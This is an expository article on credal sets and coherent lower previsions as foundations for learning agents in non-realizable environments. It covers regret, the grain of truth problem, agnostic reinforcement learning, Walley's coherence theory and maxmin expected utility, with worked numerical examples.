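# Coherent lower previsions and credal sets as foundations for cautious learning agents

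## Why would a learning agent need more than one probability distribution?

A credal set is a closed convex set of probability distributions that together represent one state of belief. A coherent lower prevision gives the lowest expected value of each uncertain payoff across the distributions in such a set. Both belong to the theory of imprecise probability, which statisticians and philosophers developed for cases where the evidence is too weak to single out one distribution. Some machine learning researchers have since adopted them as a foundation for agents that learn and act in a world they cannot fully describe. The standard theory of learning uses only a single distribution, but it relies on an assumption about the agent's hypotheses that is hard to defend outside games and simulations.

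### Environments, policies and regret

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly acts, observes what happens and collects rewards. Its past actions and observations are its history. An *environment* is a function that takes a history and a new action and returns a probability distribution over the next observation. A *policy* takes a history and returns a distribution over the agent's next action.

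The simplest environments are *bandits*, named after slot machines, where the odds of each reward depend only on the action just taken. The tutorial *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* uses the example of a bird in front of three levers. Each lever drops seeds with a fixed probability that the bird doesn't know, so the bird has to divide its time between trying out levers and stepping on the one that looks best. In a *Markov decision process*, the environment also has a state. The current state and action together determine the odds of each reward and each next state, so a poor action now can make later rewards unreachable. Many such problems are divided into episodes with a fixed number of steps, called the horizon.

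An agent that does not know its environment starts from a *hypothesis class*, the set of environments it considers. A Bayesian agent also has a *prior*, which gives each hypothesis a weight. After every observation, it multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis assigned to the observation, then rescales the weights to sum to one. It then acts on the weighted mixture, which is a single probability distribution however many hypotheses there are.

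*Regret* measures how well an agent learns. It is the expected reward of the best policy for the true environment, minus the expected reward of the agent's own policy. In a bandit with T rounds, where V is the expected reward of the best action and r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards the agent receives, this comes to

$$R_T = T\,V - \mathbb{E}[r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T].$$

If regret grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall per round goes to zero. A good learner achieves this in every environment in its class, but some classes make this impossible. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes two environments in which the first move leads permanently to heaven or to hell, and the move that leads to heaven in one leads to hell in the other. Learning theorists mostly assume there are no such traps.

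### When the true environment is missing

A learning problem is *realizable* if the true environment is one of the agent's hypotheses, and non-realizable otherwise. If a Bayesian agent's prior gives the true environment a weight w above zero, the agent's total prediction loss stays below a constant times log(1/w), a standard result that *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) restates. Even for a weight of one in a million, log(1/w) is only about 14. The bound holds even if the environment changes over time or contains other agents that learn. In the non-realizable case, w = 0 and the bound is infinite, so it no longer limits the agent's loss.

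A small example shows how badly a Bayesian predictor can then do. The predictor guesses coin tosses and has two hypotheses: the coin lands heads with probability 0.3 (prior weight 0.51) or with probability 0.7 (prior weight 0.49). In each round it guesses the side to which it assigns the higher probability. The true sequence alternates between heads and tails forever, starting with heads.

| Round | Weight on 0.3 | Weight on 0.7 | Probability of heads | Guess | Outcome |
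|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.510 | 0.490 | 0.496 | tails | heads |
| 2 | 0.308 | 0.692 | 0.577 | heads | tails |
| 3 | 0.510 | 0.490 | 0.496 | tails | heads |
| 4 | 0.308 | 0.692 | 0.577 | heads | tails |

In round 1 the probability of heads is 0.51 × 0.3 + 0.49 × 0.7 = 0.496, so the predictor guesses tails, and the coin shows heads. The update multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability it gave to heads, which yields 0.153 and 0.343, or 0.308 and 0.692 after rescaling. The probability of heads is now 0.577, so the predictor guesses heads, and the coin shows tails. One head and one tail have the same probability under both hypotheses, 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so the weights return to 0.51 and 0.49 and the cycle repeats. The predictor is wrong in every round, while someone who always guesses heads is right half the time.

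The result depends on the prior. It occurs for any prior weight between 0.5 and 0.7 on the first hypothesis. Outside that range, the predictor settles on one constant guess and is right half the time. Adding a fair coin as a third hypothesis, while keeping the other two in the ratio 51 to 49, does not fix the problem. The evidence increasingly favours the fair coin, and the predicted probability of heads converges to a half, which matches the observed frequencies. But the prediction is still slightly below a half before every head and slightly above a half before every tail, so every guess is still wrong.

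A predictor can also get frequencies wrong. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* describes a predictor that assumes a coin of unknown bias, treats all biases as equally likely, and sees one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. At the end of each long run, it gives a probability of about two thirds to the side that just came up, but the next run is twice as long and consists entirely of the other side.

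The same trouble can arise without Bayesian updating. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes an agent whose hypotheses are all bandits with two actions, one of which is always worse. One possible policy chooses the worse action as long as the observations alternate strictly between 0 and 1, then switches permanently to the better action once the pattern breaks. In any bandit, the pattern breaks after at most about two rounds on average, so this policy has tiny regret across the whole class. But in a world where the observations really do alternate, it chooses the worse action forever. The author concedes that the policy is contrived, but it shows that low regret inside a class does not imply sensible behaviour outside it.

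### Why a broader class does not solve the problem

Adding hypotheses until the class contains the truth is impractical for an agent in the physical world, because the true hypothesis would be too large. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, point out that an exact Markov description of the real world would have an astronomically large state space, and that the physical world is far more computationally complex than the agent. The agent's hardware is also part of that world, so a complete hypothesis would have to include a complete model of the agent. This is a logical problem as well as a practical one, because an agent with a perfect model of itself could look up its predicted action and do the opposite.

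A commenter on *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* doubts that complexity is the right test, because an agent may not need to simulate a hypothesis to learn it. Suppose an agent knows that a function returns either the size of a graph's largest clique (a set of points that are all connected to one another) or the size of its largest independent set (a set of points with no connections between them), but doesn't know which. Both are hard to compute in general, but a single query can distinguish them, since a graph of n points with every connection present gives n in the first case and 1 in the second. Someone replies in the same thread that the example is valid but contrived, and that it is extremely implausible that anyone could find a hypothesis class that they can specify in practice, that an agent can feasibly learn, and that contains an exact description of the universe.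 This is a judgement of plausibility rather than a theorem, but it is hard to dispute for agents in the open world.

Other agents make learning difficult even when the rules of the world are simple and known. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied infinitely repeated games in which each player holds a prior over the other's strategies. If each prior gives some weight to the strategy the opponent actually follows (a "grain of truth"), and each player acts optimally on its beliefs, play converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain more than a little by switching strategy alone. This condition is hard to meet because a player's best strategy depends on which strategies it thinks possible for the opponent, and may lie outside the set the opponent thinks possible. Enlarging the set changes the best strategy again. The *grain of truth problem* is to find a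 large class of strategies that contains the optimal responses to beliefs over that same class.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small class of strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that contains a player's optimal response, whatever prior the player has over the class. Each strategy cooperates until some fixed round, or until the opponent defects, and defects from then on. If we add tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the optimal response is no longer in the class. Leike and colleagues call this typical, since a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment.

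Their solution for large classes uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about how probable a program's outputs are, even when the program itself consults the oracle. A program could ask which of two outputs it is more likely to produce and then produce the other one. The oracle avoids the contradiction by answering such a question at random. The class of strategies that programs can compute with this oracle includes all ordinary computable strategies and the optimal responses to beliefs over the class itself. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, extended the construction and proved that Bayesian players converge to approximate equilibrium in known repeated games. In unknown games, a Bayesian player with a grain of truth may still never explore, so the proof for these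 games needs players that use Thompson sampling, which means they draw a hypothesis at random from their current beliefs and act as if it were true.

Wyeth and colleagues regard the problem as solved, but Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, still count it as open because they want a class that is general and natural. The oracle is only limit-computable, meaning a program can approximate its answers ever more closely but can never determine how close it has come. The result therefore shows that idealised players can hold mutually consistent beliefs, but it does not give an agent with fixed computing resources a class that contains equally powerful agents.

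### Agnostic guarantees

The usual remedy is to drop the assumption about the world and settle for a weaker, *agnostic* guarantee, under which the learner does nearly as well as the best policy in a given class, whatever the environment and however poor that best policy may be. In supervised learning, where the learner predicts labels from independent examples, the theory is nearly complete. A class of yes-or-no predictors is learnable in this sense exactly when its VC dimension, a measure of its richness, is finite (Li 2025, *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*). Choosing the predictor with the fewest errors on the sample is then close to the best possible use of the data. Finding that predictor can still take too much computation, and Kosoy and Pathak cite natural problems that are easy in the realizable case but intractable in the agnostic one.

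In reinforcement learning the data themselves run short. One labelled example tests every predictor in a class at once, whereas an episode is informative mainly about policies that would have taken the same actions. Picture a tree with A choices at each of H steps, and a reward at just one of its A^H end points. Each episode reaches one end point. Li gives the general lower bound: for some policy classes, any learner needs a number of samples of at least the order of

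$$\min\{A^H,\ |\Pi|,\ |\mathcal{X}|A\}/\varepsilon^2,$$

where |Π| is the number of policies in the class, |𝒳| is the number of states and ε is the shortfall that the learner may leave. With two actions and fifty steps, A^H is already above 10¹⁵, so an agent with many states and many candidate policies has no hope in the worst case. In supervised learning the requirement grows only with the logarithm of the number of predictors.

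Structure in the policy class can reduce the number of samples a learner needs. In *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced the spanning capacity of a policy class, which is the largest number of state-action pairs that its policies can reach at any one step of a deterministic environment. For policies that depart from a default action in a single state, it is only H + 1. If the learner can sample the result of any action in any state, a small spanning capacity is necessary and sufficient for learning with few samples. But an agent in the world has to play each episode from the start, and for that setting Jia and colleagues constructed a class with bounded spanning capacity that still requires more than polynomially many samples.

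Better access to the environment only partly solves the problem. In *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025) proved that the problem stays intractable whether the learner can return to any state it has already seen or can instead start from points spread well over the state space. They found an efficient method for one restricted family of environments when the learner has both kinds of access.

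All these results assume a fixed Markov decision process. If the environment contains an opponent whose moves the learner cannot see, matching the best policy in hindsight generally takes a number of episodes exponential in the horizon, as *Near-Optimal $\sqrt{K}$-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (2026) notes. Tian, Wang and colleagues proved this lower bound in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (2020). They also showed that a learner can instead feasibly compete with the minimax value of the game, the expected reward it could secure against the worst opponent.

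Another remedy is to keep the original hypotheses and accept a regret bound that grows with the distance between the true environment and the nearest hypothesis. Appel and Kosoy object that this typically requires a hypothesis that is roughly right in every state, and that realistic approximations tend to be accurate only in particular regions.

### Hypotheses about part of the world

The more modest target in games suggests a different kind of hypothesis that describes the regular part of the world and leaves the rest as a set of possibilities. Appel and Kosoy give the example of a household robot. Fixed probability distributions describe its own movements and the objects it handles fairly well. People may react to the robot's earlier actions in ways that no tractable model predicts, so for them the hypothesis gives only a set of distributions. A *robust hypothesis* assigns each action a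 credal set over outcomes instead of a single distribution. It is true as long as the world stays within the set, however complicated the process that selects a distribution from it. The agent's hypothesis class then only has to contain a true partial description of the world, which is a much weaker requirement than containing a true complete one.

For the coin tosses, one partial hypothesis is that every odd toss lands heads, while the even tosses may land either way, which is true of the alternating sequence. An agent that knows this can guess heads every time and be certain of being right at least half the time, which is already better than the Bayesian predictor with its two precise coins. Kosoy and Pathak accordingly measure regret against the best strategy for someone who knows the true partial hypothesis but not how the things it leaves open will turn out. That benchmark can be low,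 because this hypothesis guarantees success on only half of the guesses even though the alternating sequence is perfectly predictable.

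## What are coherent lower previsions and credal sets?

An agent with a partial hypothesis must value uncertain payoffs without a single probability distribution to average them over. Peter Walley set out the standard method in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991). He began with the prices at which an agent will buy and sell uncertain payoffs, asked which prices are consistent with each other, and arrived at sets of probability distributions.

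### Buying and selling prices

A *gamble* is an uncertain payoff, defined as a bounded function f that gives a real number f(x) for each outcome x. The theory assumes that every extra unit of payoff is worth the same to the agent. Money fits this assumption only for small sums, so de Cooman and Miranda (2008), in *Symmetry of models versus models of symmetry*, follow Walley in suggesting lottery tickets as the currency. Each extra ticket raises the chance of winning the prize by the same amount.

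The *lower prevision* of f, written $\underline{P}(f)$, is the highest price the agent will pay for it. The *upper prevision*, $\overline{P}(f)$, is the lowest price at which the agent will sell it. (Strictly, the agent buys at every price below $\underline{P}(f)$ and may or may not buy at exactly that price.) Selling f for some price amounts to buying −f for minus that price, so

$$\overline{P}(f) = -\underline{P}(-f),$$

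and the lower previsions alone carry all the information. If a ticket pays 1 when an event happens and 0 otherwise, its lower prevision is the *lower probability* of the event.

Bruno de Finetti based probability on betting and gave each gamble one fair price. This assumes that the agent will either buy or sell the gamble at almost any price someone names. In *Exchangeable lower previsions* (2008), de Cooman, Quaeghebeur and Miranda say this is not always realistic. Cedric Smith let the buying and selling prices differ in 1961, and Peter Williams extended de Finetti's theory to such prices in the 1970s. In Walley's theory, an agent need not trade at prices between its lower and upper previsions. The term "credal set" comes from the philosopher Isaac Levi, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014).

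The gap between the buying and selling prices distinguishes ignorance from knowledge of symmetry. De Cooman and Miranda consider a gamble that wins one euro if a coin lands heads and loses one if it lands tails. Someone who knows the coin is fair has a buying price and a selling price of 0. Someone who knows nothing about the coin, which might have two heads or two tails, can have a buying price of −1 and a selling price of 1. That person takes either side of the bet only if paid at least one euro, the largest possible loss. A single distribution that treats heads and tails alike must give each a probability of one half, so it cannot distinguish these two people.

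The running example has three possible outcomes, a, b and c. The agent will pay at most 0.2 for a ticket on a, 0.3 for one on b and 0.1 for one on c.

### Sure loss and incoherence

Suppose for a moment that the agent would pay 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 for the three tickets instead. Someone could then sell it all three for 1.2. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the agent gets 1 back and loses 0.2 whatever happens. A lower prevision *avoids sure loss* if no combination of purchases has this effect. In symbols, for any gambles f₁, …, fₙ that the agent has priced and any non-negative quantities λ₁, …, λₙ,

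$$\sup_x \big( \lambda_1 G_1(x) + \dots + \lambda_n G_n(x) \big) \ge 0.$$

Here $G_k(x) = f_k(x) - \underline{P}(f_k)$ is the agent's net gain in outcome x from buying one unit of $f_k$ at the highest price it will pay. The condition requires every such portfolio to at least break even in its best outcome. The prices of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 for the three tickets fail this condition because the net gains sum to −0.2 in every outcome.

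Avoiding sure loss is a weak requirement. As *Convex Imprecise Previsions* points out, it allows an agent to price a gamble below its smallest possible payoff, or to offer less for one gamble than for another that pays less in every outcome. An agent that refuses to pay more than 2 for something that always returns at least 3 will never suffer a sure loss from buying it, but its price is plainly too low.

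Suppose the agent with prices 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 also says it will pay at most 0.4 for a ticket on {a, b}, which pays 1 if either a or b occurs. Nobody can use these prices to impose a sure loss on the agent. But a ticket on a and a ticket on b together have the same payoff as the new ticket, and the agent will pay 0.5 for the pair, so 0.4 is too low given its other commitments.

*Coherence* excludes such mismatches. It requires that, for any priced gambles f₀, …, fₙ and any non-negative λ₀, …, λₙ,

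$$\sup_x \big( \lambda_1 G_1(x) + \dots + \lambda_n G_n(x) - \lambda_0 G_0(x) \big) \ge 0.$$

The additional term is a bet against a single gamble f₀. In the example, f₀ is the ticket on {a, b}, f₁ and f₂ are the tickets on a and b, and every λ is 1. The payoffs cancel in every outcome, which leaves −0.5 + 0.4 = −0.1, so the prices are incoherent. This fault is milder than a sure loss, as Antonucci (2012) also remarks in *Imprecise Probability Theory*. The agent has understated what it would pay for the ticket on {a, b}, and it can correct that price without giving up any of the others.

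Avoiding sure loss and coherence are equivalent for an agent with a single fair price for each gamble, as in de Finetti's theory. *Improved linear programming methods for checking avoiding sure loss* (2018) restates this theorem from Walley. The agent is willing to buy or sell a gamble at the same price, so the condition for avoiding sure loss already covers bets against any gamble.

### Three axioms

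The coherence condition is simpler when the agent has priced a whole linear space of gambles, meaning a collection that contains every sum and every multiple of its members. It is then equivalent to three axioms, which must hold for all gambles f and g and every number λ ≥ 0:

$$\underline{P}(f) \ge \inf f, \qquad \underline{P}(\lambda f) = \lambda\,\underline{P}(f), \qquad \underline{P}(f+g) \ge \underline{P}(f) + \underline{P}(g).$$

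Under the first axiom, the agent is willing to pay at least a gamble's minimum payoff. Under the second, positive homogeneity, doubling a gamble doubles the price the agent will pay for it. Under the third, superadditivity, the agent will pay at least as much for two gambles together as the total it would pay for them separately. The axioms assume that payoffs are in linear utility. A person betting large sums of money could reasonably accept either of two risky gambles alone but decline the pair.

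A package can be worth strictly more to the agent than the sum of its parts. In the example, the agent pays at most 0.1 for a ticket on c and, once it has corrected its price, at most 0.5 for a ticket on {a, b}. Each ticket is risky alone, but together they pay exactly 1 in every outcome, so the agent will pay 1 for the pair.

Several useful facts follow in a line or two. The zero gamble has price 0, so superadditivity gives

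$$0 = \underline{P}(f - f) \ge \underline{P}(f) + \underline{P}(-f) = \underline{P}(f) - \overline{P}(f),$$

and the buying price never exceeds the selling price. De Vos, de Cooman and colleagues (2025), in *A decision-theoretic approach to dealing with uncertainty in quantum mechanics*, give short proofs of this and of other consequences for measurements on quantum systems, and the same steps work for gambles. Adding a constant to a gamble adds the same constant to its price. If two gambles never differ by more than some amount, neither do their prices.

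Ordinary probability is the case where the lower and upper previsions agree for every gamble. By superadditivity, the buying price of f + g is at least the sum of the separate buying prices. Applying superadditivity to −f and −g shows that the selling price of f + g is at most the sum of the separate selling prices. If buying and selling prices are equal, the price of f + g therefore equals the sum of the separate prices. With finitely many outcomes, a price rule that is additive in this way and never sets a gamble's price below its minimum payoff is an expected value under one probability distribution, and the price of a ticket on each outcome is that outcome's probability.

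### From prices to a set of distributions

The credal set of a lower prevision contains every distribution under which none of the agent's buying prices is too high:

$$\mathcal{M}(\underline{P}) = \{\,p : \mathbb{E}_p[f] \ge \underline{P}(f) \text{ for every priced gamble } f\,\}.$$

In the running example, the credal set contains the distributions that give a at least 0.2, b at least 0.3 and c at least 0.1. These minimums add up to 0.6, which leaves 0.4 to distribute freely. Giving all 0.4 to a, b or c produces three distributions, and the credal set is the triangle with these corners. The table shows, for each corner, the expected value of a gamble that pays 10 on a, 0 on b and −5 on c.

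| Probability of a | Probability of b | Probability of c | Expected value of (10, 0, −5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 5.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

An expected value is linear in the probabilities, so over a triangle it takes its lowest and highest values at corners. The gamble therefore has a lower prevision of −0.5 and an upper prevision of 5.5. The agent will accept the gamble only if it is paid at least 0.5, and would sell it for no less than 5.5.

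By the *lower envelope theorem*, a lower prevision is coherent exactly when there is a set of distributions whose lowest expected value for each priced gamble equals that gamble's lower prevision. If the lower prevision is coherent, the set 𝓜 above is one such set. Coherent lower previsions on all gambles correspond one to one with credal sets.

Lowest expected values are coherent. Every expected value is at least the minimum payoff, and multiplying a gamble by λ ≥ 0 multiplies all its expected values by λ. Superadditivity holds because the distribution that is worst for f + g may not be the worst for f or for g.

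The converse needs a distribution in 𝓜 that brings the expected value of a given gamble down to its price. Start with a coherent lower prevision on all gambles over finitely many outcomes, and let D be the set of gambles with a lower prevision of at least 0. The three axioms make D a closed convex cone that contains every gamble without negative payoffs. Now take any gamble g and a small number δ > 0. The gamble

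$$h = g - \underline{P}(g) - \delta$$

has a lower prevision of −δ, so it lies outside D. A hyperplane therefore separates h from D. In other words, some choice of weights on the outcomes makes the weighted sum of payoffs negative for h and non-negative for every gamble in D.

None of the weights is negative, because D contains a ticket on each outcome, and they are not all zero, because the weighted sum for h is negative. Rescaled to sum to one, they form a probability distribution p. For any gamble f, f − $\underline{P}(f)$ belongs to D, so the expected value of f under p is at least $\underline{P}(f)$. Hence p belongs to the credal set. The expected value of h under p is negative, so the expected value of g under p is less than $\underline{P}(g)$ + δ. Since δ can be as small as we like and the credal set is closed, some distribution in the set gives g an expected value of exactly $\underline{P}(g)$.

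A second separation argument shows why the match is one to one. If a distribution q lies outside a credal set, a hyperplane separates it from the set, and the hyperplane's coefficients are the payoffs of a gamble whose expected value is lower under q than under any member of the set. Two different credal sets therefore never produce the same lower prevision. This requires credal sets to be convex and closed. For example, the three corners of the triangle, which do not form a convex set, produce the same lower prevision as the whole triangle. With infinitely many outcomes, the Hahn–Banach theorem replaces the elementary separation argument, the probabilities need only be finitely additive, and "closed" refers to a particular topology.

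The same mathematics allows several interpretations of the set, and the theorem does not determine which is right. De Cooman and Miranda distinguish a behavioural reading, in which the prices themselves are the agent's state of belief, from a *sensitivity analysis* reading, in which one distribution is correct and the set contains the candidates for it. Levi insisted on a related distinction between beliefs that someone has failed to specify precisely and beliefs that are themselves indeterminate. In the robust hypotheses of Appel and Kosoy, the set describes how much the environment itself can vary.

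### What follows from a few prices

An agent will usually have priced only a few gambles. The *natural extension* gives the price of every other gamble that the existing prices and coherence imply, and nothing stronger. For a gamble g it is

$$\underline{E}(g) = \sup\ \inf_x \big( g(x) - \lambda_1 G_1(x) - \dots - \lambda_n G_n(x) \big),$$

where $G_k$ is again the net gain from buying $f_k$, and the supremum runs over all finite portfolios of priced gambles in non-negative quantities. This is the highest price at which buying g does at least as well, in every outcome, as some portfolio the agent would already accept.

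The best portfolio for the gamble (10, 0, −5) has 15 tickets on a and 5 on b, which cost 15 × 0.2 + 5 × 0.3 = 4.5 at the agent's prices. It pays 15 on a, 5 on b and nothing on c, always 5 more than the gamble. The agent will therefore pay 4.5 for the gamble plus 5, and so −0.5 for the gamble alone. No other portfolio justifies a higher price, because the distribution (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) is compatible with all three ticket prices and gives the gamble an expected value of −0.5.

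The natural extension is also the lowest expected value over the credal set, so it can be computed from that set too. Antonucci treats each price as a linear constraint on the probabilities, finds the corners of the region where all the constraints hold, and takes the lowest expected value among those corners. Linear programming can find the minimum without listing the corners, though large problems can still require a lot of computation.

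If the agent's prices avoid sure loss but are incoherent, natural extension corrects them. The price of 0.4 for the ticket on {a, b} requires a and b to have a joint probability of at least 0.4. Every distribution in the triangle already gives them at least 0.5, so this constraint excludes none of them, and natural extension raises the price to 0.5. Natural extension cannot correct prices that incur sure loss. For example, no distribution gives a, b and c probabilities of at least 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 respectively, so the credal set for those prices is empty. The formula then returns an infinite price for every gamble, because buying a gamble at any price is better than holding enough copies of the losing portfolio.

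De Vos and colleagues compare this with deduction in logic. The initial prices are like premises, natural extension is like deducing all their consequences, and a sure loss is like a contradiction. A single probability distribution corresponds to a complete theory, which settles every question. On this view, requiring every agent to have a precise distribution is like accepting only complete theories.

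Verbal judgements can also serve as premises. Antonucci's examples include reading "very probable" as a probability of at least 0.75. Similarly, "b is at least as probable as c" means that a gamble that pays 1 if b occurs and −1 if c occurs has a lower prevision of at least 0.

### Related models

Several older models of uncertainty are special kinds of credal set, and the running example fits three of them. One is the model of *probability intervals*, since the example consists of all the distributions in which a has probability between 0.2 and 0.6, b between 0.3 and 0.7, and c between 0.1 and 0.5.

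It is also a *contamination set*, a model from robust statistics. Such a set starts from one distribution p₀ and mixes it with an arbitrary distribution that has weight ε. Here p₀ is (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and ε is 0.4. The lower prevision has a simple form:

$$\underline{P}(f) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[f] + \varepsilon \min f.$$

For (10, 0, −5), the expected value under p₀ is 2.5, so the formula gives 0.6 × 2.5 + 0.4 × (−5) = −0.5, as before.

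Finally, the lower probabilities form what the statistician Glenn Shafer called a *belief function*. A belief function distributes a total mass of one over sets of outcomes, and the lower probability of an event is the total mass on the sets contained in it. In the example, the masses are 0.2 on {a}, 0.3 on {b}, 0.1 on {c} and the remaining 0.4 on {a, b, c}. The 0.4 represents evidence that does not favour any outcome.

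The three models are no longer equivalent once the agent has more information. Suppose it also learns that b has a probability of at most 0.5. The intervals change to include this bound, and 0.2 of the mass moves from {a, b, c} to {a, c}. But the result is not a contamination set, because a contamination set must allow all the free probability to go to b.

What these models have in common is *2-monotonicity*. As Chau, Caprio and Muandet (2025), in *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics*, explain, this means that for any events A and B,

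$$\underline{P}(A \cup B) + \underline{P}(A \cap B) \ge \underline{P}(A) + \underline{P}(B).$$

When lower probabilities are 2-monotone, lower previsions are easy to calculate with the *Choquet integral*, which then equals the lowest expected value over all the distributions that respect those probabilities. The integral starts with the smallest payoff and adds each step up to the next payoff, multiplied by the lower probability of receiving at least that next payoff. For (10, 0, −5), it starts at −5. The step from −5 to 0 adds 5 × 0.5 = 2.5, because the lower probability of {a, b} is 0.5. The step from 0 to 10 adds 10 × 0.2 = 2, because the lower probability of a is 0.2. The result is −0.5.

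However, lower probabilities do not always determine the credal set. De Cooman and colleagues stress that gambles can express more than events when prices are imprecise. Suppose the agent in the original example adds the judgement that b is at least as probable as c. This cuts one corner off the triangle and lowers the highest possible probability of c from 0.5 to 0.4. A second agent keeps the original minimum probabilities and adds only that c has a probability of at most 0.4. Both agents have the same lower probability for every event, but the distribution (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) belongs only to the second agent's set. For a gamble that pays 1 on b and −1 on c, the first agent has a lower prevision of 0 and the second has −0.1. This cannot happen with a single distribution, because the probabilities of events fix every expected value.

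*Sets of desirable gambles* are more expressive still. They list the gambles an agent accepts, under the rules that it accepts any gamble that cannot lose, rejects any that can lose but cannot gain, and accepts sums and positive multiples of gambles it already accepts. The lower prevision of f is then the supremum of the values s for which the agent accepts f − s. If the lower prevision of (10, 0, −5) is −0.5, the agent accepts the gamble when paid more than 0.5, but may or may not accept it when paid exactly 0.5. A set of desirable gambles settles such boundary cases, so several sets can share one lower prevision. *Independent Natural Extension for Infinite Spaces* (2017) uses these sets to derive natural extension for conditional prices by finding the smallest coherent set of desirable gambles that reproduces the given prices.

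### What coherence leaves open

Coherence constrains how an agent's prices relate to one another, but it does not determine which credal set the agent should use. De Cooman and Miranda consider someone who knows nothing about a die and therefore gives all six faces the same lower probability. Any value from 0 to 1/6 is coherent. At 1/6, the credal set contains only the distribution of a fair die. At 0, the natural extension is the *vacuous* lower prevision, whose credal set contains every distribution and which prices each gamble at its minimum payoff. Between these extremes, the person has to decide how much to assume. Chau and colleagues note that machine learning researchers typically build lower probabilities from a set of probabilistic predictors or from predictive intervals. Coherence gives no reason to prefer one construction over another.

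Coherence also does not guarantee that the credal set contains the true distribution. Suppose the true probabilities of a, b and c are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, which lie outside the triangle. The gamble (10, 0, −5) then has an expected value of −3. The agent's prices are coherent, but it still accepts the gamble if it is paid just over 0.5, and so loses almost 2.5 per round on average. The Bayesian predictor that guessed every toss of the alternating coin wrongly was also coherent. The vacuous set is sure to contain the true distribution, but an agent that holds it would demand a payment of 5 to take the same gamble, however favourable the true probabilities were.

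## How should an agent choose when its beliefs are a credal set?

A coherent lower prevision gives the highest price an agent will pay for a single gamble. It does not determine which of several gambles to take, because each may be better than the others under some distribution in the credal set. Under the best-known rule for such cases, *maxmin expected utility*, the agent chooses the option whose lowest expected utility over the credal set is highest. The usual argument for this rule starts from a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961.

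### Ellsberg's two urns

*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) describes an experiment with two urns, each holding 100 balls that are either red or black. One urn has 50 of each colour, and the subject knows nothing about the mix in the other. Someone draws a ball from each urn, and a correct bet on its colour pays $100. Many people don't care which colour they bet on, but they prefer either bet on the known urn to either bet on the unknown one.

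No single probability distribution fits these preferences. Someone who prefers the known urn must think red and black each have a probability below one half in the unknown urn, yet the two probabilities have to sum to one.

A credal set can represent a preference for betting on an urn known to be half red and half black over one whose proportions are unknown. Suppose a winning bet pays $100 and a losing bet pays nothing, utility is linear in money, and the probability of red in the unknown urn lies anywhere in [0.5 − t, 0.5 + t], for some t above zero. The lowest expected value of a bet on red is 100(0.5 − t) dollars, at the lower end of the interval, and a bet on black has the same lowest expected value at the upper end. A maxmin agent values each bet at its lowest expected value, so with t = 0.1 it values each bet on the unknown urn at $40 and each bet on the known urn at $50.

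According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many experimental subjects show this kind of preference, though some experiments suggest it is rarer than most people suppose. Al-Najjar and Weinstein offer a rival explanation, in which subjects suspect that whoever offers the bet has some advantage over them. An agent with one precise prior could share that suspicion. How people bet does not settle how an agent ought to choose, a question Gilboa and Schmeidler addressed with a set of axioms.

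### The maxmin theorem

The theorem, which Gilboa and Schmeidler published in a journal in 1989, concerns preferences between *acts*. An act assigns a lottery with known odds to each state of the world. An agent can mix two acts by letting a device with known odds, such as a fair coin, decide in each state which act's lottery it receives. A constant act gives the same lottery in every state. The axioms are:

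- Weak order: the agent can rank any two acts, and its ranking is transitive.
- Continuity: if f is better than g and g is better than h, some mixture of f and h is better than g, and some other mixture of them is worse than g.
- Monotonicity: if f gives at least as good a lottery as g in every state, f is at least as good as g.
- Certainty independence: the agent prefers f to g exactly when it prefers a mixture of f with a constant act to the same mixture of g with that constant act.
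- Uncertainty aversion: if the agent is indifferent between f and g, any mixture of the two is at least as good as either.

Expected utility theory has a stronger independence axiom, which covers mixtures with any act. A cautious agent can violate this axiom when betting on the unknown urn. Suppose that t = 0.1 again and that the agent is indifferent between a bet on red and a bet on black. Each bet is then mixed, half and half, with a bet on black. The mixture of red and black wins with probability one half whichever colour comes out, so it is worth $50. The mixture of black with black is still a bet on black, worth $40. The agent therefore prefers the first mixture, but the stronger axiom requires it to remain indifferent.

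The first mixture is a hedge because the bet on black does well exactly when the bet on red does badly. Certainty independence applies only to mixtures with constant acts, which cannot hedge, so the agent can still value hedges. Uncertainty aversion adds that the agent must rank a mixture of two equally good acts at least as high as either act alone.

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that preferences satisfy the five axioms exactly when there are a utility function u and a non-empty closed convex set 𝓜 of probability distributions such that

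$$f \succeq g \iff \min_{p \in \mathcal{M}} \mathbb{E}_p[u(f)] \ \ge\ \min_{p \in \mathcal{M}} \mathbb{E}_p[u(g)].$$

The utility function is unique up to the choice of zero and unit. The credal set is unique unless the agent is indifferent between all acts.

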